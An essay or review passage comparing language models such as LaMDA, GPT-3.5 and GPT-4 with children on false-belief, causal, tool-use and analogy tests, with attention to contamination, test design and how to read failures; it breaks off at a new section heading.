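Some of GPT-4's exam questions were in its training data. Such contamination is a particular problem with children's tests because psychologists have published so much about the classic experiments. Even a word that is new to every child may have appeared in a model's training data. In pilot runs, LaMDA cited earlier papers in its answers, so Kosoy and colleagues changed the names and objects.

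A model can also benefit from the training data without having seen the exact question. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers. Something like it probably explains the results in Ullman (2023), *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In the original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe the label. Michal Kosinski had found that GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the word for what Sam believes is in the bag. From results like this he concluded that the best models did as well on such tasks as nine-year-olds. Ullman then changed the story in ways that should not confuse anyone who understood the original. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the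 popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. When he left the bag opaque but added that Sam could not read, it gave 98%.

Sometimes a test contains a clue that lets the test-taker answer correctly without the ability being tested. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A German study of 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answers, and with questioners whose faces he could not see. Hans failed in both conditions, because he had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. For a language model, the clue might be a word that appears more often in the right options than in the wrong ones.

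Kosoy and colleagues suspect that tuning with human feedback also makes models look more capable than they are. If the people who rate a model's answers mark down childish mistakes, those mistakes may disappear without any improvement in the underlying ability, and outsiders cannot tell which ones have been removed. GPT-4 had been tuned this way, unlike LaMDA.

### Errors that wrong a model

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind or system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular test. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know that hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think infants do know this but forget the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to get it. If so, the infants have the competence but fail because Piaget's test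 also requires memory and coordination.

Hu and Frank found a similar gap in language models. They took pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked each model which sentence was more grammatical, and separately compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. The 13 models, all with openly available parameters, generally did better on the comparison of probabilities, and some did little better than chance on the question. An experimenter who only asked the question would have wrongly concluded that those models could not tell the sentences apart.

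The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank could not test GPT-4, because their method needs probabilities that are unavailable for closed models. Extrapolating the trend to models of GPT-4's size would suggest that GPT-4's answers to plain questions reflect its competence better than a small model's answers reflect its own.

Children also get help that a prompt may leave out. An experimenter shows them the machine working, may give them a practice turn, and checks that they are following. The nearest equivalent for a model is a few worked examples in the prompt, and omitting them makes the task harder for the model than for the child. The examples have to teach the format without giving away the answer, which can be difficult.

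One prompt also doesn't establish the limit of what a model can do. Ullman found this out by accident. In an earlier version of his paper, he reported that GPT-3.5 also failed a second question about the transparent bag, which asked what snack Sam loves eating. The failure apparently came from an extra space before one of the sentences. Removing the space changed the likelier answer from "chocolate" to "popcorn".

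This makes it hard to know how much weight to give a failure. Ullman thinks that one failure can outweigh many successes. If a program gets a hundred easy products right, such as 3 × 7, but completely fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers and not learned to multiply. Yet plenty of people who have learned to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, because it also takes a good memory. A failure is therefore most informative when the altered test requires no extra abilities. One of Ullman's alterations comes close to this. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. The question about Mark is no harder, but GPT-3.5 predicted that he would also think the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it.

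### Frank's advice and Mitchell's principles

Three weeks after GPT-4 came out, Frank (2023) complained on Twitter that many tests of models' cognitive abilities were deeply flawed. Some people were drawing conclusions from a single screenshot. He compared this to asking one person on the street a computer science question and concluding from the answer what people in general can compute.

Frank asked for at least dozens of test items and dozens of answers, several ways of presenting the task, and an argument that the task measures the ability in question. He also asked for a control condition, a version of the task that differs only in the thing under study. For false beliefs, psychologists ask the child where an object is in a photograph taken before the object moved. This requires keeping track of an old location and a new one, as the Sally task does, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.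 If a model fails both versions, its difficulty is not specifically with other minds. After others replied, Frank added that the items should be new to the model, and that testers should vary settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

Mitchell set out six principles in a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Like Frank, she asks for control experiments and new variations on the test items. But she begins with the tester's tendency to see human traits in animals and machines. Her example is a monkey that seems to be smiling but is terrified. She also wants researchers to investigate how a system arrives at its answers, to separate competence from performance, and to study its errors and publish negative results instead of reporting only a percentage score.

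Even good studies can fall short of these standards. Kosoy and colleagues altered the items, kept the original control questions, and gave LaMDA a zero whenever it failed one. But they ran each task only ten times, fewer than Frank's minimum.

### A model playing a child

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, wrote prompts meant to lower the models' scores. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six, each in conversation with a parent. Some prompts stated only the child's age. Others first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children come to understand minds. The rest gave no age but opened with about a hundred turns of real conversation involving a child of the intended age.

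The parent then acted out a false-belief task. In one version, Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer while he is at the playground, and the child says where Maxi will look for it. In the other, a candy box turns out to contain pencils, and the child says what her twin sister will expect to find inside.

The models answered correctly more often, and used more complex language, when they simulated older children. Real children develop the same way, and most manage these tasks by four and a half. But the imitation was far from perfect. GPT-4 often got the chocolate question right even when simulating a one-year-old, though real children that age are only starting to say single words. One simulated two-year-old answered "Cupboard!", which the scoring rules counted as correct, but the model had added a note presenting the answer as the mistake of a child too young to understand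 what Maxi knows.

Each model had the same parameters whether it was playing a two-year-old or a six-year-old, so its score as a two-year-old did not show the most it could do. Milička and colleagues conclude that every test of a model also tests the examiner's skill in setting up a suitable character. This warning is useful, but taken too far it would excuse any failure, since someone can always blame the prompt. If a model fails on dozens of varied prompts, some with worked examples, it probably cannot do the task. Milička and colleagues also think it plausible that both tasks were in the training data, so a right answer from a simulated six-year-old may be recalled rather than worked out.

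### A checklist for comparisons with children

- Which model did the researchers test, and how old were the children? Have later studies confirmed what the children did?
- Could the model have read this test or a similar one? Did the researchers change the story as well as the names?
- Does the written version state something that children had to notice for themselves, or remove something they could use?
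- Did the model get an equivalent of the children's demonstrations and practice?
- How many items, prompts and repeated runs does the score rest on?
- Is there a control that would expose a right answer reached by a shortcut, or a failure that has nothing to do with the ability in question?
- What mistakes did the model make, and do children make the same ones?

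## How did models compare with children on causes, tools and other minds?

In 2023 Kosoy and colleagues gave LaMDA twelve classic experiments from child psychology. The experiments covered four domains: perception, social and moral understanding, causal reasoning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want). They used a version of LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, one of two that researchers could use in published work, though not Google's latest.

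Kosoy and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and four people, two of them from outside the project, scored the answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA got 5 if all its answers were correct, which they treated as a child's level. It got 4 for at least 75% correct, 3 for at least 50%, 2 for at least 25% and 1 for less than that. It got 0 if it failed a control question, made something up or gave an irrelevant reply. No children took part, so the comparison relies on the results of earlier experiments with children.

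| Domain | Average score | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | 4.33 | Preferring a helper to a hinderer: 5.0 | Helping someone who faces an obstacle: 3.62 |
| Perception | 2.91 | Noticing that someone pursues a goal irrationally: 4.2 | Counting birds behind a curtain: 1.64 |
| Theory of mind | 2.86 | Sally and Anne task: 3.74 | Altered false-belief story in which one character tells the other about the move: 2.1 |
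| Causal reasoning | 1.34 | One gear pushing another: 3.42 | Blicket test, hardest condition: 0.44 |

LaMDA's strengths did not follow the order in which children develop, so, like ConceptNet, it can't be matched to a single age. It did badly at counting the birds, a version of a task that five-month-olds manage, but much better on the Sally and Anne task, which is meant for four- and five-year-olds. Kosoy and colleagues think that LaMDA did best where people had already written down the knowledge it needed. For example, stories are full of helpers and villains, and LaMDA always preferred the helper. But it sometimes offered help to someone who had dropped something on purpose, whereas young children distinguish that from an accident.

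The middle scores are hard to interpret. Kosoy and colleagues describe LaMDA's theory of mind as no better than chance, including its score of 3.74 on the Sally and Anne task. But on their scale, a score between 3 and 4 means mostly correct answers, and because an irrelevant reply earns 0, it is unclear what score guessing would produce.

### Which objects are Zerpdas?

LaMDA did worst on causes. On the easiest causal task, which concerned gears, it scored 3.42 when the correct answer was that gear A pushed gear B, but 2.02 when the correct answer was that the two gears turned each other. The three- to five-year-olds in the original experiment went by what they saw and accepted the unusual arrangement as readily as the usual one. LaMDA seems to have relied on the arrangement that people describe more often.

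The other causal tasks were blicket tests. One of them went like this:

1. The prompt described an unfamiliar machine and gave LaMDA information about what made it play music.
2. It used a made-up name, "Zerpda", for the objects with this power.
3. LaMDA had to say which objects were Zerpdas.
4. The correct answer was whichever objects set the machine off, regardless of what they looked like.

LaMDA scored 0.98 and 1.06 in the two conditions of this task, which experimenters had designed for three- and four-year-olds. It confidently identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig, and at other times it replied with links to web pages.

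In a harder blicket test, the child must also work out whether the machine needs one blicket or two. For example, the red and blue blocks might each do nothing alone, but light up the machine when both are on it. If one blicket were enough, the first two trials would rule out both blocks, and the machine could not have lit up on the third. So this machine must need two blickets at once, and red and blue are both blickets. If a green block also does nothing alone, it could still be a blicket, because no single block can start this machine. The child would have to try the green block together with the red one to find out.

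Psychologists call the general rule an overhypothesis, because it determines which guesses about the blocks are worth considering. LaMDA scored between 0.44 and 1.12 in the four conditions that tested this. Supplying a hypothesis about the machine made no consistent difference. With it, LaMDA's score rose from 0.44 to 0.92 when one block was enough, but fell from 1.12 to 0.76 when the machine needed a combination.

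LaMDA averaged 0.88 across the six blicket conditions. An average below 1 means that some answers scored 0, so the score partly reflects made-up or irrelevant replies, or failures on the control questions, which makes it a poor measure of causal reasoning. If a four-year-old answered a question about blocks by describing a wig, the experimenter would check that she had understood the question before deciding that she could not reason about causes.

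The LaMDA results don't show how GPT-4 would have done on the blicket tests. GPT-4 was a stronger model than LaMDA, which Kosoy and colleagues put on a par with GPT-3. OpenAI had also tuned GPT-4 with human feedback, which helps a model keep to the question. GPT-4 would therefore probably have scored higher than LaMDA, but a higher score could have come from better reasoning or just from fewer irrelevant replies.

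Kosoy and colleagues suggest that LaMDA failed because a language model cannot explore the world, which is how children learn about causes. This may be true, but their experiment does not test it. The prompts supplied the evidence, so LaMDA had nothing to explore, and it still failed to draw the conclusion.

### Giving the models a child's own evidence

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes a more direct comparison. The researchers let children play with an on-screen blicket machine and asked them to work out how it operated. Even four-year-olds chose for themselves which blocks to try, discovered which were blickets, and used them to start the machine. The researchers then told several language models which blocks the children had tried together and whether the machine had responded each time, and asked whether a particular block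 was a blicket.

The models did not infer the correct rule from this evidence, although the children had needed only a handful of observations. This study was better designed than the LaMDA study because the children and the models had the same data. The children still had the advantage of choosing each trial themselves, presumably to settle something they were unsure about, while the models received a list of trials that someone else had chosen.

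Yiu and colleagues name the models as ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA, and do not name GPT-4. They give no scores and no number of children, so readers cannot tell whether the models nearly succeeded or failed completely. Some models also cited the group's earlier blicket articles as the source of their answers, as LaMDA had done.

They also tested two programs built to learn by trial and error, after training them on every rule the machine might follow. These programs were still "extremely limited" compared with the children, which makes it less likely that the language models lacked only exploration.

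### Drawing a circle without a compass

The same article reports GPT-4's scores in an experiment on tools. Yiu and colleagues asked people and models to solve practical problems without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, one could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot works because one can trace its round bottom, while the ruler is no use for drawing circles and the stove is irrelevant. In a separate task, they asked which of the same objects went best with a compass. The answer was the ruler, since both belong in a geometry set.

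Forty-two children aged three to seven, with an average age of 5.7, took part along with 30 adults. The children watched animations, and the models received the accompanying text. Because the order of the options could affect a model's answer, Yiu and colleagues gave each model every problem six times, once for each possible order. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Who or what answered | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object could replace it? |
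|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 (a late version of GPT-3) | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Yiu and colleagues had predicted that models would do well on the first question and worse on the second, because text contains plenty about compasses and rulers but little about drawing circles with teapots. The weaker models fit this prediction well. FLAN-T5 scored 29 points lower on the second question than on the first, and text-davinci-003 got only 9% of the second question's answers right. Random choice would get a third right, so text-davinci-003 must have tended to choose a wrong object, presumably the ruler.

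GPT-4 fits the prediction less well. It dropped by only seven points, and it scored nine points below the children on the second question. The standard errors were about 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children, so the nine-point gap has a standard error of roughly 5.3 and could well be chance. The gap of nearly twenty points between GPT-4 and the adults is much too large to be chance. When Yiu and colleagues discuss GPT-4 separately, they too compare it with adults. They conclude more broadly that machines may need more than text and images to match "the kinds of innovation that a small child can produce". The results for the other four models support this conclusion better than GPT-4's do.

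The format also made the problem easier, because the teapot was one of three options and nobody had to think of it. Making a new tool from scratch is much harder, but Yiu and colleagues note that young children also find this difficult, so such a test might not have separated GPT-4 from a five-year-old either. The difference in materials does not seem to explain the children's success. In work still under way when Yiu and colleagues wrote, children managed the task from a written description without pictures.

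It is unclear why GPT-4 did so much better than the others. OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, which might help with the shapes of objects. It had also tuned the model with human feedback, which Yiu and colleagues suspect may only have removed obvious mistakes. Whatever the cause, most of the gap between models and children on this task disappeared in the four months between the releases of text-davinci-003, in November 2022, and GPT-4. The blicket experiments include no comparable figures for GPT-4. All these results come from models available in 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 would do on causes or tools.

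### Forty stories about false beliefs

There is much more evidence about other minds, and much of the argument concerns 40 false-belief tasks that Kosinski (2023) gave to several models in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70% of them, a score he compared with that of six-year-olds. After reviewers criticised the tasks, he revised them and added controls, and the same model then solved 5%.

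Half of the tasks in the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), involve a container with a misleading label, like the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other half, someone moves an object while the main character is away. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the study, to reduce the risk that they were in the models' training data.

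Each task has eight versions. In the basic version of the popcorn story, Sam should believe the false label. In three control versions, she should believe the truth because she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. The other four versions repeat these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each version, the model completes one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam believes. It solves the task only if it gets all sixteen completions right. Guessing randomly between "popcorn" and "chocolate" would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

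A model that always answers as if the main character is mistaken will pass every ordinary false-belief story without tracking what anyone knows, but it will fail the controls in which Sam looks inside the bag. A similar shortcut seems to have helped the older models. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 originally solved 90% of the tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% once he added the controls. GPT-3.5 also solved 20%, which is below the average for three-year-olds.

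GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the others. Kosinski compared its overall score with the combined results of 178 studies of children and concluded that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds. No child took his versions of the tasks, and he scored GPT-4 more strictly than most experimenters score children. It might have matched somewhat older children if it had only had to pass ordinary false-belief stories.

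Kosinski also fed GPT-4 some of the stories one sentence at a time. After the sentence stating that the bag contained popcorn, GPT-4 completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "popcorn". "Chocolate" became more likely after the story mentioned the false label, and GPT-4 chose it every time once the story added that Sam did not look inside. The answers should change this way if the model were tracking what Sam knew. Kosinski also argued that scores on the two types of task probably reflect a single ability because they were almost perfectly correlated. This argument is weaker. The eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the newer and larger ones were better at most things, so their scores on almost any two language tests would be strongly correlated.

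### Small changes to the stories

Besides Ullman's alterations involving transparent bags and Sam's inability to read, GPT-3.5 failed others in which the character had been told the truth or already knew it. In one, a friend tells Sam beforehand to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes the friend. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 97% probability as Sam's belief. In another, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the false label herself, but after she reads it GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 87%. In the story about John's cat, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat to the box. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John would think the cat was still in the basket.

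Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to go wrong when Sam read the label at the end of the story. The last detail about the bag apparently affected the model's answer more than everything Sam already knew. GPT-4 may have shown a trace of the same weakness in one of Kosinski's controls. When Sam opened the bag, looked inside and only then read the label, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer 11.5% of the time. It was almost never wrong when the cousin phoned after Sam had read the label.

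Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight variations that GPT-3 failed, which does not show how often a model fails in general. He added that failures can have irrelevant causes, as when poor children failed an intelligence-test question because they did not know what a regatta was. A model that fails the story about a transparent bag may not know what "transparent" implies. This is a reasonable explanation for that failure, but not for the failure on the story where Sam wrote the label herself, because there the model only had to remember who had filled the bag. Kosinski's own controls also support Ullman's suspicion about the older models, whose scores fell sharply once the controls were added.

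When Kosoy and colleagues tried four of Ullman's alterations on LaMDA, it scored between 2.1 and 2.78, compared with 3.74 on the basic Sally and Anne story. But none of this was evidence about GPT-4, which Ullman had not tested.

### Eleven models and 73 schoolchildren

Most of these studies compared a model's score with children's scores from older experiments. For *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues gave the same tests to children and models. They recruited 37 children aged seven or eight and 36 aged nine or ten from two Dutch schools, and tested eleven models in spring 2023. Seven of the models, including GPT-4, were tuned to follow instructions, and their prompts stayed close to the children's questionnaires and included no worked examples.

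The younger children did two kinds of Sally and Anne task. The harder kind requires working out what one person thinks another person thinks. In the story, an ice-cream van is by a fountain when Anne goes home for her wallet. The ice-cream man tells Sally he is moving to the swings and later tells Anne too, but Sally does not know he has told Anne. When Sally hears that Anne has gone to buy ice cream, she should think Anne went to the fountain. The same children also read seven "strange stories", in which people do not mean what they say. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is delighted. Each test came in its original wording, in a version with new names and objects, and in a new scenario on the same theme.

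GPT-4 did better than the children on nearly everything. It scored close to perfect on the strange stories, and almost as well when the scenarios were new. The older children also answered true-or-false questions about nested thoughts, such as what Helen thought Sam believed about her. GPT-4 was the only model to do well on this test, and it cannot have read this version before because nobody had published it. It still scored higher than the children when the questions became more complicated than what one person thinks another thinks.

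The exception was the ice-cream task. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored higher than the children on the original wording, but substantially lower when the same kind of false belief appeared in a new scenario. The children themselves did badly on this test, which seven-year-olds should find manageable. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.45 on the simple Sally and Anne task and 0.225 on the harder one. Van Duijn and colleagues think this was partly because the children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and partly because full marks required an explanation as well as a correct answer.

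GPT-4's results therefore depended heavily on the kind of test. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to handle irony and misunderstanding from text because books and online forums contain so much of both, whereas the Sally and Anne tasks depend on following what people can see and do in a particular place. They found that none of the four models without instruction tuning reached the children's level overall. Most of the eleven models did worse than the children, so GPT-4's success was unusual even in 2023.

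### Do people fail the altered stories too?

Ullman assumed that anyone who understood other minds could handle his alterations. He chose them to reflect principles that young children already grasp, but did not test them on children or adults. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave versions of them to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman would have expected, but people also failed half of the alterations.

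If people who certainly have a theory of mind get an altered story wrong, a model's mistake on the same story cannot show that the model lacks one. Strachan and colleagues note that many of the alterations also change the physical situation. Someone who gets the transparent box wrong may have stuck to a familiar plot, or may not have considered that the box's contents are visible.

Even the question about Mark, who moved the cat himself, may be confusing. Ullman writes that both men return and do not know what happened in the room while they were away. This is true of Mark, because he moved the cat before he left, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that he does not know where the cat is. Still, human mistakes only partly excuse the models' failures, because people passed the other half of the alterations and may have failed for different reasons from the models. A person can skim over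 the word "transparent" in a familiar-looking story, whereas a model receives every word but may give too little weight to one that rarely changes how such stories end.

Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B all scored at or near the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories, as people did. Scores were about the same on newly written stories. GPT-3.5 did better here than in Kosinski's study, where it scored 20%, mainly because Kosinski also required a model to pass the true-belief controls.

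Strachan and colleagues' results for social blunders show that a model can fail for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not say. This counted as wrong, and GPT-4 scored well below people. But when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every story right. It could evidently draw the inference but usually did not give it as an answer to the original question. LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say that characters didn't know things, whether or not they did.

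### What a pass would prove

Ullman rejects the dilemma that Kosinski's results seem to present, which is that either models that pass false-belief tests have a theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it and psychologists have been wrong to rely on them with children. The same score can be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a machine, because children have read far less than a model and we have reason to think that their minds are built differently. This position is consistent, but a sceptic who takes it can no longer say what score would change his mind, and has to look at how the model produces its answers.

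Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think researchers disagree partly because some are asking whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them by the same sort of computation. They imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test, in which an animal or a child sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and reaches up to touch it. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

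But the engineer wrote the robot's rule with the test in mind, and nobody wrote such a rule for GPT-4. The robot shows that a system can pass without tracking beliefs, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 did so. Kosinski's controls also make it unlikely that GPT-4 used a rule as simple as the robot's. It may still have relied on a large collection of more specific habits, learned from many stories, that work in most cases and fail in unfamiliar ones. The result on the new version of the ice-cream task fits this account, but it would also fit a model that tracks beliefs and makes mistakes when a story has too many of them.

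Hu and colleagues also criticise the tests used against the models, because a story with several unusual alterations may measure general reasoning more than theory of mind. But they cite a study in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 tracked characters' beliefs yet struggled to say what someone should do about them. This is a more serious weakness than a mistake about a label, since people mostly use their understanding of other minds to decide how to act.

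In February 2025 Hu and colleagues judged that the evidence was still mixed and that newer tests had not brought researchers closer to agreement. That July, in a letter replying to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls to rule out learned associations. They recommended building up a case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as researchers who study animals do. By then GPT-4 had matched young children on ordinary false-belief stories, and the disagreement had moved to altered stories, new scenarios with one belief inside another, and acting on what someone else believes.

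The July 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* still illustrates the dispute with Kosinski's result for GPT-4 and Ullman's for GPT-3.5. Those findings are compatible, because an older model can fail where a newer one succeeds. The stronger evidence against GPT-4 is that it fell below seven- and eight-year-olds on the rewritten ice-cream task, and that Strachan and colleagues found the GPT models did poorly on Ullman's alterations.

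## How do models compare with children on analogies and on seeing?

Much of the argument over false beliefs concerned small changes to familiar stories, because a model that had read the originals might already know the endings. With analogy puzzles, researchers can make a bigger change by keeping the rule and replacing everything it applies to. Someone who has understood the rule should still be able to use it.

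Three- and four-year-olds can solve analogies such as "body is to feet as table is to what?" if they know enough about bodies and tables. On harder puzzles, young children often fall back on association. Asked "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to what?", they may answer "egg" instead of "chicken coop". Both examples appear in Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, which compares children with models on a purer kind of analogy.

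### If abc changes to abd

Suppose abc changes to abd, and ijk must change in the same way. Most people answer ijl, because they take the rule to be that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. People seldom answer ijd, though it follows the rule that the last letter becomes d. Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in 1984. They suit both children and language models because they require very little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet.

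In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles better than college students. Critics suspected that GPT-3 did well because it had seen the ordinary alphabet so often. When they gave it the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, its scores fell. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also tried an alphabet of symbols, which was very difficult for the GPT models but not for people.

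Stevenson, Mitchell and colleagues added children to the comparison. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch Montessori school, 62 adults, and four models from 2024. Each person solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then five in the Greek alphabet, which looks somewhat similar but was new to the children, and then five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. Part of the invented alphabet ran `@ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. If `@ %` changes to `@ ^`, then `# ~` should change to `# {`, because the second symbol moves two places along each time.

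The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and the symbols were a secret code. They gave each model the full alphabet before every puzzle, along with the earlier puzzles and its answers to them, so that it could improve as it went along. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who or what answered | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
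| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did about equally well in all three alphabets, while every model did worse in Greek and worse still with the symbols. GPT-4o scored near the adults in the first alphabet but well below the children with the symbols. None of these four models is a 2023 system, but the researchers also tested GPT-4. They report that the newest and largest model of each type did best, so GPT-4 presumably did no better than GPT-4o.

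Overall, the children got 66% of their answers on the puzzles right, about the same as GPT-4o's 65%. Both did worst on a puzzle that required going backwards through the alphabet, where 38% of the children's answers and 39% of GPT-4o's were correct. The children's wrong answers tended to be further from the expected answer than the models' were. The children differed from the models in how much the unfamiliar alphabets affected their answers.

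Part of the models' decline may come from the marking. Literal answers, like ijd in the first example, counted as wrong, although a model that answers ijd has found a rule, if an unusual one. People never gave literal answers, but they made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Gemma's. The published totals don't show how much of GPT-4o's decline the marking explains, but it explains less than half of Llama's. Even if all of Llama's literal answers came in the symbol puzzles, counting them as correct would raise its score there from 27% to about 51%, compared with 79% in the Latin alphabet.

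### Is the trouble with analogy or with counting?

Stevenson and colleagues tested the rules one at a time to find out where the models went wrong. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which does not require knowing the order. They had trouble going back one place or forward two with the symbols. The researchers concluded that the models did not carry over the idea of an alphabet as an ordered list, even though the list was in the prompt.

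Webb, Holyoak and Lu drew the opposite conclusion in their reply to earlier critics, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). A counterfactual task changes one of the usual assumptions of a familiar task, such as the order of the alphabet. GPT-4 could solve puzzles in a new alphabet if it wrote and ran a program that gave each letter a position and calculated which letters came before and after it. This suggests that GPT-4 could find the analogy, and that it failed because it lost track of the letters' order in an unfamiliar alphabet.

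Stevenson and colleagues object that children don't write programs to solve analogies. This is true, but the program only does the counting. GPT-4 still has to work out from the example that the last letter moves one place along, and then write a program that applies this rule to the new string, which is most of what people mean by solving an analogy. However, an eight-year-old can count two places along a short list without a computer, so trouble with counting explains GPT-4's errors but is still a weakness.

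The follow-up tests suggest that counting is only part of the explanation. When asked which symbol came before or after another, Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, yet it solved only 46% of the symbol analogies. GPT-4o could name neighbouring letters in Greek, but its analogy score was 22 points lower in Greek than in Latin. Both models could identify the order but often failed to use it when they also had to find the rule.

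The researchers also limited each answer to ten tokens, so a model could not write out the alphabet or number the symbols before answering. A child can look back at the list and count under her breath. Stevenson and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the models of 2024 could not transfer the rule when they had to answer immediately, but weaker evidence about what the same models could do if allowed to reason in writing first.

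### A picture puzzle in three steps

Letter strings are text, which suits a language model. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures to test analogies, so that children who cannot read can take the test. Eunice Yiu and Alison Gopnik had also worked on the tool study in which GPT-4 came close to the children. One of the models tested in *KiVA* was GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, so the results apply directly to a 2023 system.

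Earlier visual tests, such as the ARC puzzles, used abstract grids and arbitrary rules. KiVA uses toys and household objects. Each puzzle shows an object before and after a change. It may change colour, become larger or smaller, turn, or flip into its mirror image, or the number of objects may go up or down by one or two. There are then three questions, all multiple choice:

1. What changed? In one puzzle, the answer might be the number of objects.
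2. How did it change? Perhaps one more object appeared.
3. What would the same change do to a different object? The player chooses one of three pictures.

Anyone who gets the first question wrong skips the second but still answers the third. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time on the first question and a third of the time on the others.

Forty-two children aged three to five did ten puzzles each, and 250 adults together covered all 1,400. The adults were nearly perfect on every question. The children did much better than chance on the first two questions and could then apply the change to a new object.

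GPT-4V usually identified what had changed, and it was better than the children at recognising that an object had turned or changed colour. It did worse at describing how the object had changed, and worse still at applying the change to a new object. It did better with colour and size than with number, rotation and reflection. According to Yiu and colleagues, neither GPT-4V nor the other three models could match a three-year-old on number or reflection.

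So GPT-4V's difficulties began at the second step and were greatest at the third. Some of its wrong choices at the third step presumably followed from a mistake at the second. But even when the researchers gave the models the correct rule, the models failed to apply it to number, rotation and reflection. They were also inconsistent, often choosing a different picture when given the same puzzle again, especially at the third step.

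Different prompts did not improve the models' scores. The researchers tried solved examples, step-by-step instructions, rounds of self-checking and turning the puzzle into computer code. The comparison does favour the children a little, because they had a practice puzzle with feedback and the researchers excluded any child who failed it three times. The first two questions also seem to have helped the children, since another group of 20 did worse at the third step without those questions. But GPT-4V was asked the first two questions too.

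The strongest model in the study was a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. It did better than GPT-4V but still trailed the children on number and reflection. It tended to make mistakes on the kinds of puzzle that the children also found harder and that took adults longest. This is some evidence against the idea that models find things difficult in a completely different order from people, though it comes from a narrow set of tasks.

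### Mazes, blocks and five-legged cats

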